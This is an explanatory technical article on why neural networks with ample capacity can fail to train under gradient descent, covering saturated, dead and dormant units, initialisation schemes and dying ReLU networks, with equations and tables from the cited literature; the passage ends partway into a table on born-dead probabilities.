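# Why neural networks with ample capacity can fail to train: saturated units, dead units and loss of plasticity

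## What a network can represent and what gradient descent can find

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit combines its input numbers using adjustable coefficients, called weights, and outputs one number. Training searches for weights that make the network's outputs match a set of examples. Almost all practical training uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly calculates and makes a small change to each weight to reduce the error. This usually works. Failures are puzzling when good weights are known to exist, either because someone has proved it or because someone has written them down.

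The *representational capacity* of a network, which researchers often call "expressivity", is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training can find that setting. *Trainability* is whether a given optimiser can reach a low training loss (a measure of error on the training examples) from a given starting point and within a given budget. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) point out in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* that expressivity does not ensure trainability, and that finding the best weights is in some cases NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every instance.

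### Universal approximation

The best-known result about capacity is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and Kurt Hornik with two colleagues proved versions of it in 1988 and 1989. According to the theorem, a network with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) can approximate any continuous function to within any positive tolerance everywhere on a closed and bounded region, provided the layer has enough units.

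With one input, a network can approximate a target function by adding up triangular bumps. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2026) builds networks by hand from such bumps, called "hat" functions, which rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0. The units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One unit computes max(0, x − a), another computes max(0, a − x), and their sum is the distance of x from the bump's centre a. A further unit subtracts that distance from 1 and outputs 0 if the result is negative. Three ReLU units in a single layer can also produce the bump. To approximate the target, the bumps are centred at closely spaced points, narrowed to fit the spacing, and each multiplied by the target's value at its centre. Their sum is a chain of straight segments that meets the target at each of those points, and finer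 spacing brings it as close to the target as desired.

Whoever builds this network knows the target function and sets each weight accordingly, whereas gradient descent has only examples, a random start and the local slope of the loss. The theorem does not say how to find the weights, and its basic form does not say how many units a particular function needs. It also does not describe how the network behaves on inputs outside the chosen region.

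### How gradient descent moves a unit's weights

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units. Unit j multiplies the input x by its incoming weights $w_j$ and adds an adjustable constant, the bias $b_j$. The sum is the unit's *preactivation* $z_j$. An activation function σ turns the preactivation into the unit's output, its activation, and the network adds up the activations using outgoing weights $v_j$:

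$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\sigma(z_j),\qquad z_j=w_j\cdot x+b_j.$$

A common loss is half the sum of squared errors over the examples $(x_i, y_i)$. Its gradient with respect to the incoming weights of unit j is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,v_j\,\sigma'(z_{ij})\,x_i ,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the unit's preactivation on example i. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this quantity from the weights, and the size of the multiple is the learning rate. Every term in the sum is a product of the error, the outgoing weight, the slope of the activation function at the current preactivation, and the input. That slope is the *activation derivative*. A unit whose activation derivative is tiny hardly changes its incoming weights, however large the error. Outgoing weights behave differently, because their gradient contains the activation σ(z) and not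 its slope.

Backpropagation computes such gradients for networks of any depth by applying the chain rule backwards from the output layer. For each unit in an inner layer, it sums the error signals from the layer above, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and multiplies the total by the unit's activation derivative. That product times an incoming activation is the gradient for the corresponding incoming weight. Backpropagation also passes the product to the layer below, so small derivatives in successive layers compound, which is the vanishing-gradient problem of deep networks.

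Three activation functions recur throughout the literature. The sigmoid maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it to the range from −1 to 1, and the output of ReLU (rectified linear unit) has no upper limit.

| Function | Formula | Derivative | Derivative at −10 | at 0 | at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-z})$ | $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ | 0.000045 | 0.25 | 0.000045 |
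| Tanh | $(e^{z}-e^{-z})/(e^{z}+e^{-z})$ | $1-\tanh^2(z)$ | 0.000000008 | 1 | 0.000000008 |
| ReLU | $\max(0,z)$ | 0 below zero, 1 above | 0 | undefined; software picks a value | 1 |

Suppose a sigmoid unit has a single input that always equals 1, no bias, and a learning rate of 0.1, and the rest of the gradient (error times outgoing weight) stays at 1. At preactivation 0, one step moves the incoming weight by 0.025. At preactivation 10, the same error signal moves it by 0.0000045, about 5,500 times less. The slope grows as the preactivation falls, so the unit is not stuck forever, but it needs roughly 220,000 steps to get from 10 to 5 and then only about 1,600 more to get from 5 to 0. A training run of 50,000 steps would end with the preactivation still well above 9, and an observer could easily conclude that the unit had stopped learning.

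### Saturated, dead and dormant units

A unit is *saturated* when its preactivations lie where its activation function is nearly flat. Sigmoid and tanh flatten out at both ends, while ReLU is flat only on the negative side, where its slope is exactly zero. Saturation is a matter of degree, and a unit may be saturated on some examples but not others.

A *dead* unit, called "frozen" in some papers, has an activation derivative that is zero or negligible on every input in the data, so its incoming weights get little or no update. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) write the ReLU derivative as 1 when the preactivation is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If a ReLU unit's preactivation is negative on every example, the gradient is therefore zero for its incoming weights and bias. Its outgoing weights get no update either,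 because the unit's output is zero. In the first hidden layer, whose inputs are the data themselves, plain gradient descent on the same data can never revive such a unit. A dead unit in a later layer may recover, because changes in the layers below can shift its inputs.

*Dormant* is a different label, which Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for networks that learn from rewards. They give unit i in a layer of H units the score

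$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|},$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the unit's activation on input x and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the data. The score is the unit's mean absolute activation divided by its layer's average, so a typical unit scores about 1. A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at most a chosen threshold τ. Sokar and colleagues used a threshold of 0 for their first measurements and 0.1 for most of their later experiments, where a unit with a tenth of the average activity counts as dormant.

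Dormancy depends on a unit's output and death on its gradient, so a unit can be dormant without being dead, or dead without being dormant. A ReLU unit with small positive preactivations has a low score, which makes it dormant, but its activation derivative is 1, so it can still learn. A sigmoid unit whose preactivation is 10 on all the data barely learns, even though its output is close to 1 and probably among the highest in its layer. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on all the data is both dormant and dead.

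In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked the units of a network learning to make a simulated dog walk, both by activation and by gradient. A repair method that reinitialised units with low activation scores missed many that received little gradient and reset a significant number that were still learning well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to newer design features, including layers that rescale activations and variants of ReLU that keep a slight slope below zero, which weaken the relationship between a unit's output and its gradient. They propose the same kind of ratio with gradient magnitude in place of activation. That measure is closer to what matters for training, but a low value can have more than one cause. A unit whose outgoing weights are near zero also receives little gradient, even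 when the derivative of its activation function is not small.

### Representing, reaching and generalising

A network can perform badly for three reasons. There may be no setting of its weights that computes the desired function, or such a setting may exist but the optimiser does not reach it. The network may also fit the training examples but fail to generalise, meaning that it is wrong on new inputs. *When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the error on the training examples into two parts, which correspond to the first two causes. The "expressive error" is the lowest error that any weights could achieve, and the "optimization error" is whatever the algorithm leaves on top of that.

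An experiment by Kawaguchi and Huang shows that a network can have ample capacity and train successfully without being able to generalise. They generated 50,000 images of pure noise, gave each a random label from 0 to 9, and trained a standard 18-layer image network on them. Training accuracy reached 100%, so the network could represent the labels and the optimiser found weights that fit them. The network still couldn't generalise, because random labels for new images are unpredictable.

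Poor accuracy on new data is not evidence of an optimisation failure, because a network can fit its training data well and still generalise poorly. High training error is better evidence, but it can also occur because the network cannot represent a good fit. To attribute the error to the optimiser, we also need reason to believe that good weights exist, such as an explicit construction or another training run that found some in the same architecture.

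### Why failure is surprising

Gradient descent has worked remarkably well in practice from the start, even though the loss of a neural network is not convex. Gradient descent can get stuck in valleys of the loss surface that are not the deepest one, or on flat stretches where the gradient is close to zero. David Rumelhart and colleagues, whose 1986 work made backpropagation widely known, admitted that they had no guarantee it would work, but reported that "the error propagation scheme leads to solutions in virtually every case". *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) repeats the remark and adds that a rigorous learning theorem may never come.

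For wide networks, however, there are theorems. Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent drives the training loss to zero in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, under the following conditions:

- No two inputs are parallel, all inputs have length 1, and the labels are bounded. (The requirement on length is a convenience that they can relax.)
- The incoming weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The outgoing weights start at random as +1 or −1, and in the main theorem they stay fixed.
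- The number of hidden units is at least of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$, where n is the number of examples, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and λ₀ is a positive number that depends on the inputs.

The proof follows the network's predictions and not its weights. Let u be the list of predictions on the n examples and y the list of labels. For very small steps,

$$\frac{du}{dt}=H(t)\,(y-u),$$

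where the entry of the matrix H for examples i and j is the inner product of the two inputs times the fraction of hidden units that are active on both. If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above some positive bound, the whole error shrinks at least at that rate, so it falls exponentially. At a random start each unit is active on any given example with probability one half, and with many units H is close to its expected value, whose smallest eigenvalue is λ₀. Width also keeps it there. The correction is spread over so many units that each one moves only slightly, few of them switch on or off for any example, and H hardly changes.

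A dead unit contributes nothing to H because no example activates it. The guarantee therefore depends on the activation derivative as much as the failures do. The derivative also limits where some of the proofs apply. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020) proves convergence to zero loss for deep networks with one layer that has as many units as there are examples. The proof does not carry over to ReLU, in part because it requires an activation function whose slope is always above zero.

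### How wide is wide enough

A fairly small network can represent an exact fit to its training data. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) showed that a three-layer ReLU network with about √N hidden units can fit most sets of N examples exactly. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) showed that roughly √N parameters in total are enough if the inputs are not too close together. For smooth activation functions, Zhang and colleagues showed that 2N/d units in one hidden layer are enough, where d is the number of inputs per example.

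Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, reports that earlier proofs of global convergence for deep ReLU networks required every hidden layer to have a width of at least order N⁸. The figures below apply the formulas to 50,000 examples with 1,728 inputs each, the size of Kawaguchi and Huang's noise images. They leave out constants and other factors, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful.

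| Result | What it establishes | Hidden units required | For 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Good weights exist (smooth activation) | 2N/d | 58 |
| Yun and colleagues | Good weights exist (ReLU) | √N | about 220 |
| *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* | Gradient descent reaches zero loss (smooth activation) | N, in one layer | 50,000 |
| Du and colleagues | Gradient descent reaches zero loss (ReLU, one hidden layer) | N⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
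| Deep ReLU proofs before Nguyen | Gradient descent reaches zero loss | N⁸, in every layer | 3.9 × 10³⁷ |

The 18-layer network that fitted the noise images has 11,169,994 parameters, so theorems that require 10²⁸ units do not explain why it trained. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which extended the approach to deep networks, describes its widths as "still very large".

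Later work has closed much of the gap, but under added conditions. Nguyen's proof requires one wide layer, whose width is linear, quadratic or cubic in the number of examples, depending on how the weights are initialized. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) mentions a result in which the width grows only as a power of the logarithm of the sample size, but it relies on a property of two-layer ReLU networks that deep ones lack. Kawaguchi and Huang reduced the total number of parameters to roughly the number of examples times the number of outputs. Their theorem applies to smooth activations and guarantees that some architecture of that size trains when the learning rate is chosen separately for each weight, but other architectures of the same size may not.

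Some of the remaining gap seems real rather than an artefact of loose proofs, because the solutions that use the fewest parameters are very odd. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) describes one. The network first maps every input to a point on a line. It then sorts the points into blocks and stores two enormous integers for each block, whose binary digits encode the points' positions and labels respectively. Later layers unpack the digits, compare each stored position with the current input, and output the matching label. Vardi and colleagues proved that weights with a great many digits are unavoidable when there are far fewer parameters than examples. It is hard to imagine gradient descent assembling such a lookup table in small steps from a random start.

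A larger network does not automatically make the search easier. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks*, wrote down zero-loss weights without using gradient descent and found that once a network is wide enough, extra depth can hinder gradient descent. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, covers modern designs, including transformers, and requires only one block wider than N times d. The conclusion is weaker, however, because training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes but the loss need not be zero.

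Networks of modest size can compute parity, which is whether the number of ones among some chosen input bits is odd. But Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that gradient descent cannot learn parities in any reasonable number of steps, so any explanation of its success that applies to every target must be incomplete. This does not contradict the guarantees for wide networks, because they concern a fixed list of examples. A function of k bits has 2ᵏ possible inputs, so if the list includes them all, a width that is polynomial in the number of examples is exponential in k.

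Finally, the proof by Du and colleagues requires randomly initialized weights. Weights carried over from earlier training do not meet that condition, however wide the network is. Researchers observe loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to learn from new data, in networks with such carried-over weights.

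## Deep sigmoid networks that stop learning at the start of training

The convergence theorems for wide networks assume random initial weights, but a random start does not ensure that a deep network will train. Before 2006, researchers had little success training networks with many hidden layers. The methods that then succeeded trained the networks or set their initial weights in new ways. One example is unsupervised pre-training, which adjusts the layers on unlabelled inputs before ordinary training begins. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) investigated what goes wrong without these methods by recording the activations and gradients in every layer during ordinary gradient descent from a random start.

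### The experiment

Glorot and Bengio's networks had one to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each, followed by a softmax output layer, which converts its sums into class probabilities. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. They started all biases at 0 and, following a common rule at the time, drew each weight uniformly at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the layer below. Each update used a batch of ten examples, and they chose the learning rate based on the validation error after five million updates.

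The experiments used four image datasets. Three were finite: the handwritten digits of MNIST, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and a set of 37-by-37-pixel greyscale images from ImageNet. The fourth, Shapeset-3×2, was a program that draws one or two shapes (triangles, parallelograms or ellipses) at random positions, sizes and angles. The network has to name the shapes present, which gives nine classes. The program can keep drawing new images throughout training, so overfitting cannot explain a high error on Shapeset.

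To track saturation, Glorot and Bengio measured every layer's activations on the same 300 test examples throughout training. In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the top hidden layer's activations fell to nearly 0 very early, while the three layers below had mean activations above 0.5. Learning slowed in the whole network. Around epoch 100, the top layer slowly began to leave saturation on its own, and the first hidden layer began to saturate at the same time. In a network with five hidden layers, the top layer stayed saturated throughout training.

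The table gives the test errors, in per cent, for networks with five hidden layers. "Normalised" refers to the initialisation that Glorot and Bengio then proposed, and softsign is the function x/(1 + |x|).

| Activation | Initial weights | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Old | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |
| Tanh | Old | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.9 | 70.58 |
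| Tanh | Normalised | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |
| Softsign | Old | 16.27 | 1.64 | 55.78 | 69.14 |
| Softsign | Normalised | 16.06 | 1.72 | 53.8 | 68.13 |

The sigmoid network had enough capacity to match the tanh network's 15.60% error on Shapeset. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid, rescaling the tanh network's weights and adjusting its biases gives a sigmoid network of the same size with identical outputs. The sigmoid network did worse because gradient descent did not find such weights.

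The severity of the stall varied between datasets. Glorot and Bengio observed similar saturation on the other datasets, but a five-layer sigmoid network still learned to classify MNIST digits with an error of 2.21%. Whether saturation stops learning permanently seems to depend on the difficulty of the task as well as on depth.

### Why the top layer falls to zero

Glorot and Bengio's explanation starts at the output layer, which computes softmax(b + Wh) from its biases b, its weights W and the activations h of the top hidden layer. In a randomly initialised network, h varies from image to image, but this variation is of little use for predicting the class. Training quickly fits the biases to the class frequencies, because this requires no information from the image. Wh then mostly adds noise to a prediction based on those frequencies. Gradient descent can lower the loss by shrinking Wh, and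 one way to do that is to push h towards 0.

A sigmoid unit's activation h is near 0 only when its preactivation is strongly negative, where the function is nearly flat. The slope is h(1 − h), so at h = 0.01 it is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of its maximum. The layers below then receive very little gradient and learn hardly any useful features. Until they learn some, h remains uninformative and training keeps holding it near 0.

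The slope is never exactly zero, however, so the lower layers keep changing slowly. Once their features begin to predict the class, the output layer can use h to reduce the loss, and the top layer moves out of the flat region. This would explain why the four-layer network recovered. An additional layer weakens the error signal further, which is probably why the five-layer network did not recover before training ended. Even the sigmoid networks that recovered ended with worse solutions than tanh networks.

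Glorot and Bengio offered this plausible account as a hypothesis and did not test it directly, for example by holding the output biases fixed. Sigmoid networks that began with unsupervised pre-training did not saturate in this way, as the hypothesis predicts, because their lower layers already compute useful features when supervised training begins. However, pre-training also changes the weights in other ways. In 2019, the lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* still described the reasons for tanh's advantage over the sigmoid as "not quite clear".

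Tanh avoids this problem because its output is 0 when its preactivation is 0, where its slope reaches its maximum of 1. The same pressure on h therefore moves a tanh unit to where gradient passes most easily. Tanh networks with the old initial weights saturated in a different pattern, starting with the first hidden layer and moving up one layer at a time. By the end of training, many activations in the lower layers were close to −1 or 1. Glorot and Bengio could not explain this sequence. The networks still learned, but their error on Shapeset was much higher than with normalised initial weights.

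Softsign has the same range as tanh but flattens far more gradually. At a preactivation of 10 its slope is 0.008, about a million times that of tanh. The layers of softsign networks saturated less and did so together. These networks performed almost equally well with either initialisation.

### How the gradient shrinks from layer to layer

Saturation in the top layer does more damage if the error signal is already weak by the time it reaches the lower layers. Write $\delta^{(l)}_k$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the preactivation of unit k in layer l, and f for the activation function. If every layer has n units, backpropagation gives

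$$\delta^{(l)}_k=f'\big(z^{(l)}_k\big)\sum_{j=1}^{n}W^{(l+1)}_{jk}\,\delta^{(l+1)}_j .$$

Glorot and Bengio assume that the network starts in a linear regime, meaning that preactivations are so close to 0 that f′ is approximately 1. They also assume independent weights with mean 0. Each of the n terms then contributes a variance of Var(W) times Var(δ), so

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\delta^{(l)}\big)=n\,\mathrm{Var}(W)\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\delta^{(l+1)}\big).$$

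A uniform distribution between −a and a has variance a²/3. Under the old rule, a is 1/√n, so Var(W) is 1/(3n) and each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1/3. After five layers, about 0.4% of the variance (1/243) is left. Adding units to each layer does not help, because the old rule makes the weights smaller as n grows, which keeps the factor at 1/3.

A variance of 0.4% of its original value corresponds to a typical gradient about 6% of its original size, so the reduction is less severe than the first figure suggests. The activations also shrink by the same factor per layer going up. The gradient of a weight is the activation below it times the δ above it, so weights in low layers combine large activations with small δ, and weights in high layers combine small activations with large δ. The two effects cancel, and at the start of training the weight gradients have the same variance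 in every layer. Glorot and Bengio found this in their measurements and were surprised by it until they worked out the theory. A larger learning rate can compensate for a reduction that is the same in all layers. As training continued, however, the weight gradients came to differ in size between layers, so no single learning rate suited them all.

The derivation does not apply to the sigmoid, whose slope at 0 is 1/4. The gradient's variance is proportional to the square of the slope, so under otherwise similar assumptions each layer multiplies the variance by 1/16 × 1/3, or 1/48. After five layers, about four billionths of the variance remains, so a typical gradient is 0.006% of its original size. The cancellation also fails, because the activations of a sigmoid network stay near 0.5 instead of shrinking from layer to layer toward the output.

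Measurements support this. In *Successfully and Efficiently Training Deep Multi-layer Perceptrons with Logistic Activation Function* (2022), Yilmaz and Poli recorded the first weight updates in sigmoid networks with 15 hidden layers. When the initial weights had mean 0, the updates were substantial near the output but close to zero in the first layer and many of the layers after it.

### Initial weights that preserve the variance

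The remedy that Glorot and Bengio proposed follows from the formula. The variance stays constant if n Var(W) equals 1. When neighbouring layers differ in width, activations on the way up require Var(W) = 1/n_in and gradients on the way down require Var(W) = 1/n_out, where n_in and n_out are the numbers of units in the layers below and above the weights. Their compromise is

$$\mathrm{Var}(W)=\frac{2}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}},$$

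which for a uniform distribution means limits of $\pm\sqrt{6}/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}$. Between layers of 1,000 units, the limits rise from 0.032 to 0.055. This modest change, which researchers now call Glorot or Xavier initialisation, cut the error of the five-layer tanh network on Shapeset from 27.15% to 15.60%.

ReLU needs a different constant, because it is not linear around 0. If preactivations are symmetric around 0, half of the units output 0 and have a slope of 0. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, showed that this halves the variance in both directions:

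$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\delta^{(l)}\big)=\tfrac12\,n\,\mathrm{Var}(W)\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\delta^{(l+1)}\big).$$

Setting the factor to 1 gives Var(W) = 2/n, now called He initialisation. The table compares the rules for layers of equal width, assuming preactivations near 0 for sigmoid and tanh.

| Activation | Initial weights | n Var(W) | Mean squared slope | Factor per layer | Gradient variance left after 5 layers |
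|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Old | 1/3 | 1/16 | 1/48 | 0.0000004% |
| Sigmoid | Glorot | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0.0001% |
| Tanh | Old | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.4% |
| Tanh | Glorot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| ReLU | Glorot | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3% |
| ReLU | He | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 100% |

Kaiming He and colleagues compared the initialisations in the last two rows on ImageNet photographs. A 22-layer ReLU network trained with either, although its error began to fall sooner with theirs. A 30-layer network trained only with theirs, because with Glorot's weights its gradients dwindled and learning stalled completely, even when they trained it for longer. By the formula, Glorot's weights shrink typical gradients to about 1/2,000 of their size over 22 layers and to about 1/33,000 over 30, so gradient descent can still work when gradients shrink considerably.

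### Where the linear assumption breaks

Tanh is approximately linear near 0, but its output is always slightly closer to 0 than its input, and these small losses accumulate with depth. *Beyond Gaussian Initializations* (2025) reports that under Glorot or He initialisation the activations of very deep tanh-like networks collapse towards 0. The paper's alternative initialisation keeps them well spread through 10,000 layers. That result concerns the first forward pass, so it does not by itself show that such a network would train well.

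Initial weights that are too large can saturate the first hidden layer before training starts. *Machine learning with neural networks* points out that if the weights have variance 1 and a unit has N inputs of ordinary size, its preactivation is typically around √N. With 1,000 inputs that is about 32, which is large enough to saturate a sigmoid unit.

The assumption also fails once training is under way, because the weights are no longer independent of the activations and units have moved away from 0. Glorot and Bengio acknowledged that their variance calculations do not describe this stage. In their tanh networks with the old initial weights, gradients shrank towards the lower layers at the start of training, but this trend soon reversed.

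Preserving the variance keeps the average error signal at a constant size, but some signals may still grow while others vanish. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, studied a stricter condition, under which the network preserves the size of nearly every error signal. Tanh networks can come close to meeting it if preactivations are small and each initial weight matrix is orthogonal (it leaves the lengths of vectors unchanged, here up to an overall scale). ReLU networks cannot, because half of their units are off however the weights are scaled. In networks 200 layers deep, all of which preserved the variance, the best tanh version learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU version. This shows that a very deep network can train well with an activation function that has flat ends, but not that it can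 do so with the sigmoid that Glorot and Bengio tested, since the "sigmoid" in the title refers to S-shaped functions such as tanh.

### Is the network or the optimiser at fault?

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) studies an extreme case of flatness. The activation function $u$ is a staircase with 55 steps, which rounds the preactivation down to the nearest level on a known list. The labels are $y=u(v^*\cdot x)$ for some unknown weights $v^*$ (leaving out the bias), so a single unit with the right weights fits them perfectly. But the slope of the staircase is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the weights.

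They tried three ways of keeping gradient descent and changing the model:

- A sum of sigmoids in place of the staircase gave a slope to follow, but training was much slower and sometimes failed completely. A bad initial bias could leave the unit on a wide flat stretch.
- A ReLU network with three hidden layers of 100 units found a reasonable fit but was inaccurate at the jumps.
- A classifier that treated each step as a separate class blurred the boundaries between them.

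The fourth approach kept the staircase unit and changed the update rule. The gradient of the squared error contains the slope of u as a factor, and the "forward-only" rule leaves it out:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(u(w\cdot x)-y)\,x\big],$$

where η is the learning rate. It was the most accurate of the four and the quickest to train.

The rule works because u never decreases, so when the unit's output is higher or lower than the label, its preactivation must be wrong in the same direction. Hence $(u(w\cdot x)-u(v^*\cdot x))(w\cdot x-v^*\cdot x)$ is never negative, and on average a small step moves w towards $v^*$ whenever some outputs are wrong. The error contains enough information to find the solution, but multiplying it by a zero derivative removes that information.

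For this unit, the optimiser is clearly what fails, since a different update rule finds good weights for the same function. This result does not automatically extend to deep networks. The proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which follows earlier work on the same rule, covers only one layer and requires a limit on how steeply u can rise. A staircase with jumps exceeds that limit, so the proof does not cover even their own experiment.

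Yilmaz and Poli cite an earlier study that trained sigmoid networks with up to seven hidden layers by adding a small positive constant to the sigmoid's derivative during backpropagation. This changes the update rule but not the function that the network computes.

Yilmaz and Poli kept the standard update rule but drew the initial weights from a distribution with a mean of −8/n, never below −1, and a standard deviation of 0.1. In their approximate model, each layer multiplies the expected gradient by n times the mean weight times the sigmoid's slope. The slope is at most 1/4, so the mean must exceed 4/n in size to keep the gradient from shrinking. A positive mean of that size would push all activations towards 1 and saturate the units. With a negative mean, high activations in one layer lower those in the next, which keeps the units out of the sigmoid's flat regions.

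They tested this on six classification problems, using networks of 10 layers with 10 units each and 15 layers with 100 units each. With Glorot initialisation, not one of 30 runs on any problem succeeded. With the negative mean, nearly all did. The main exception was a 15-layer network that was still improving when training ended. The architecture, activation function and optimiser were the same in both cases. The datasets were small, with between 128 and 3,186 examples, so the method may not work as well on harder problems. *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Standard Logistic Activations is Feasible* (Sansone, 2017) likewise argues that careful initialisation is enough to train deep sigmoid networks. Deep sigmoid networks can learn, but gradient descent from the usual starting points fails to train them.

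### What modern methods have changed

Batch normalisation addresses saturation during training as well as at the start. For each unit, it subtracts the mean of the preactivations over the current batch and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps most of them out of the sigmoid's flat tails. It then applies a learned scale and shift. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) includes these so that the network can undo the normalisation if that is best, and therefore loses no representational capacity.

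Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalisation on Inception, a deep image classifier, with sigmoids in place of its ReLUs. Without batch normalisation, the sigmoid version never did better than chance (one in a thousand). With it, accuracy reached 69.8%, against 73.0% for the ReLU version with the same settings. The successful sigmoid run also had a learning rate five times higher, no dropout (a method that randomly switches off units during training) and several other changes, so normalisation may not explain all of the improvement.

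*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) credits ReLU, variance-preserving initialisation and residual connections with solving the vanishing-gradient problem. An active ReLU unit does not weaken the error signal as a sigmoid does, and a residual connection carries a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Together with normalisation, these methods have largely eliminated the failure Glorot and Bengio observed, in which a deep network stalls at the start of training.

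Networks can still have flat regions. An inactive ReLU unit blocks the gradient completely, and in a narrow network every unit in a layer can be inactive at once. Some designs also need functions with flat ends. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which process sequences step by step, use sigmoids as gates that control how much information passes, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe saturation as a major problem there. Networks that learn circuits of logic gates are another example. In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), a sigmoid version trains only if its initial weights are not too far into the flat region, and a version based on a sine wave, which has no flat ends, is slightly more accurate.

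Initialisation also sets only the starting weights, so units that begin with healthy gradients can still saturate after long training, especially when the data change.

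## Narrow ReLU networks that cannot be trained to compute |x|

A sigmoid unit's slope never reaches zero, so a stalled sigmoid network may eventually recover. A ReLU network can fail more completely, even when the target is as simple as the absolute value function. Since

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

two hidden units are enough to compute it exactly. A deeper network with two units per layer can compute it too. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the later layers can copy the two values upwards until the output layer adds them.

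Lu, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, tested whether training finds such weights. Their ten-layer network had nine hidden layers of two units each and an output layer. They used He initialisation and trained on 3,000 points between −√3 and √3 with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Of 1,000 runs, 93.6% ended with a network that gave the same output for every x, 4.2% ended "half-trained", and only 2.2% recovered |x|.

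The choice of target function made little difference to how often the networks collapsed. When Lu and colleagues replaced |x| with x sin(5x), 91.9% of runs collapsed to a constant, and 93.8% did when they used a function with a jump.

### How a whole layer switches off

If both units in one hidden layer have negative preactivations on every training example, the layer always outputs zeros. The layers above then receive the same input every time, so the network's output is constant.

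Training cannot undo this because the activation derivatives in the dead layer are all zero, so no gradient reaches its incoming weights or any weights below it. Some weights and biases above it still receive a gradient, but they can only change the value of the constant. Lu and colleagues proved that the same holds for every gradient-based method. Such methods rescale gradients or combine them with earlier ones, which makes no difference if they are all zero. With squared error, the best constant is the mean of the labels, which for |x| on this interval is about 0.87.

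Lu and colleagues call a network "born dead" if it is already constant on the data before training. In their simulations, about 88% of networks with this shape were born dead, and another 5.6% collapsed during training.

A collapse does not always show up in the loss. *An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks* (2025) compares two trained networks of depth 8, one of which had become constant. The constant network had the lower mean squared error, although its worst error was larger.

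### How the risk depends on depth and width

Lu and colleagues proved that, when the initial weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, the probability that a network is born dead tends to 1 as its depth grows at fixed width, and to 0 as its width grows at fixed depth.

A short argument gives an upper bound on this probability. Take one nonzero input x and suppose that some unit in the layer below is active on it. Flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias flips the sign of its preactivation. Both versions are equally likely, so the unit is off with probability 1/2. All N units in a layer are off with probability $2^{-N}$. In a network of L layers, x therefore gets through all L − 1 hidden layers with probability $(1-2^{-N})^{L-1}$, and if it does, the network is not born dead. Hence

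$$P(\text{born dead})\le 1-(1-2^{-N})^{L-1}.$$

For ten layers of width 2, the upper bound is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%. Lu and colleagues also derived a lower bound for networks with one input and no biases. The table compares both bounds for ten-layer networks with the results of their simulations.

| Units per layer | Lower bound | Simulated | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
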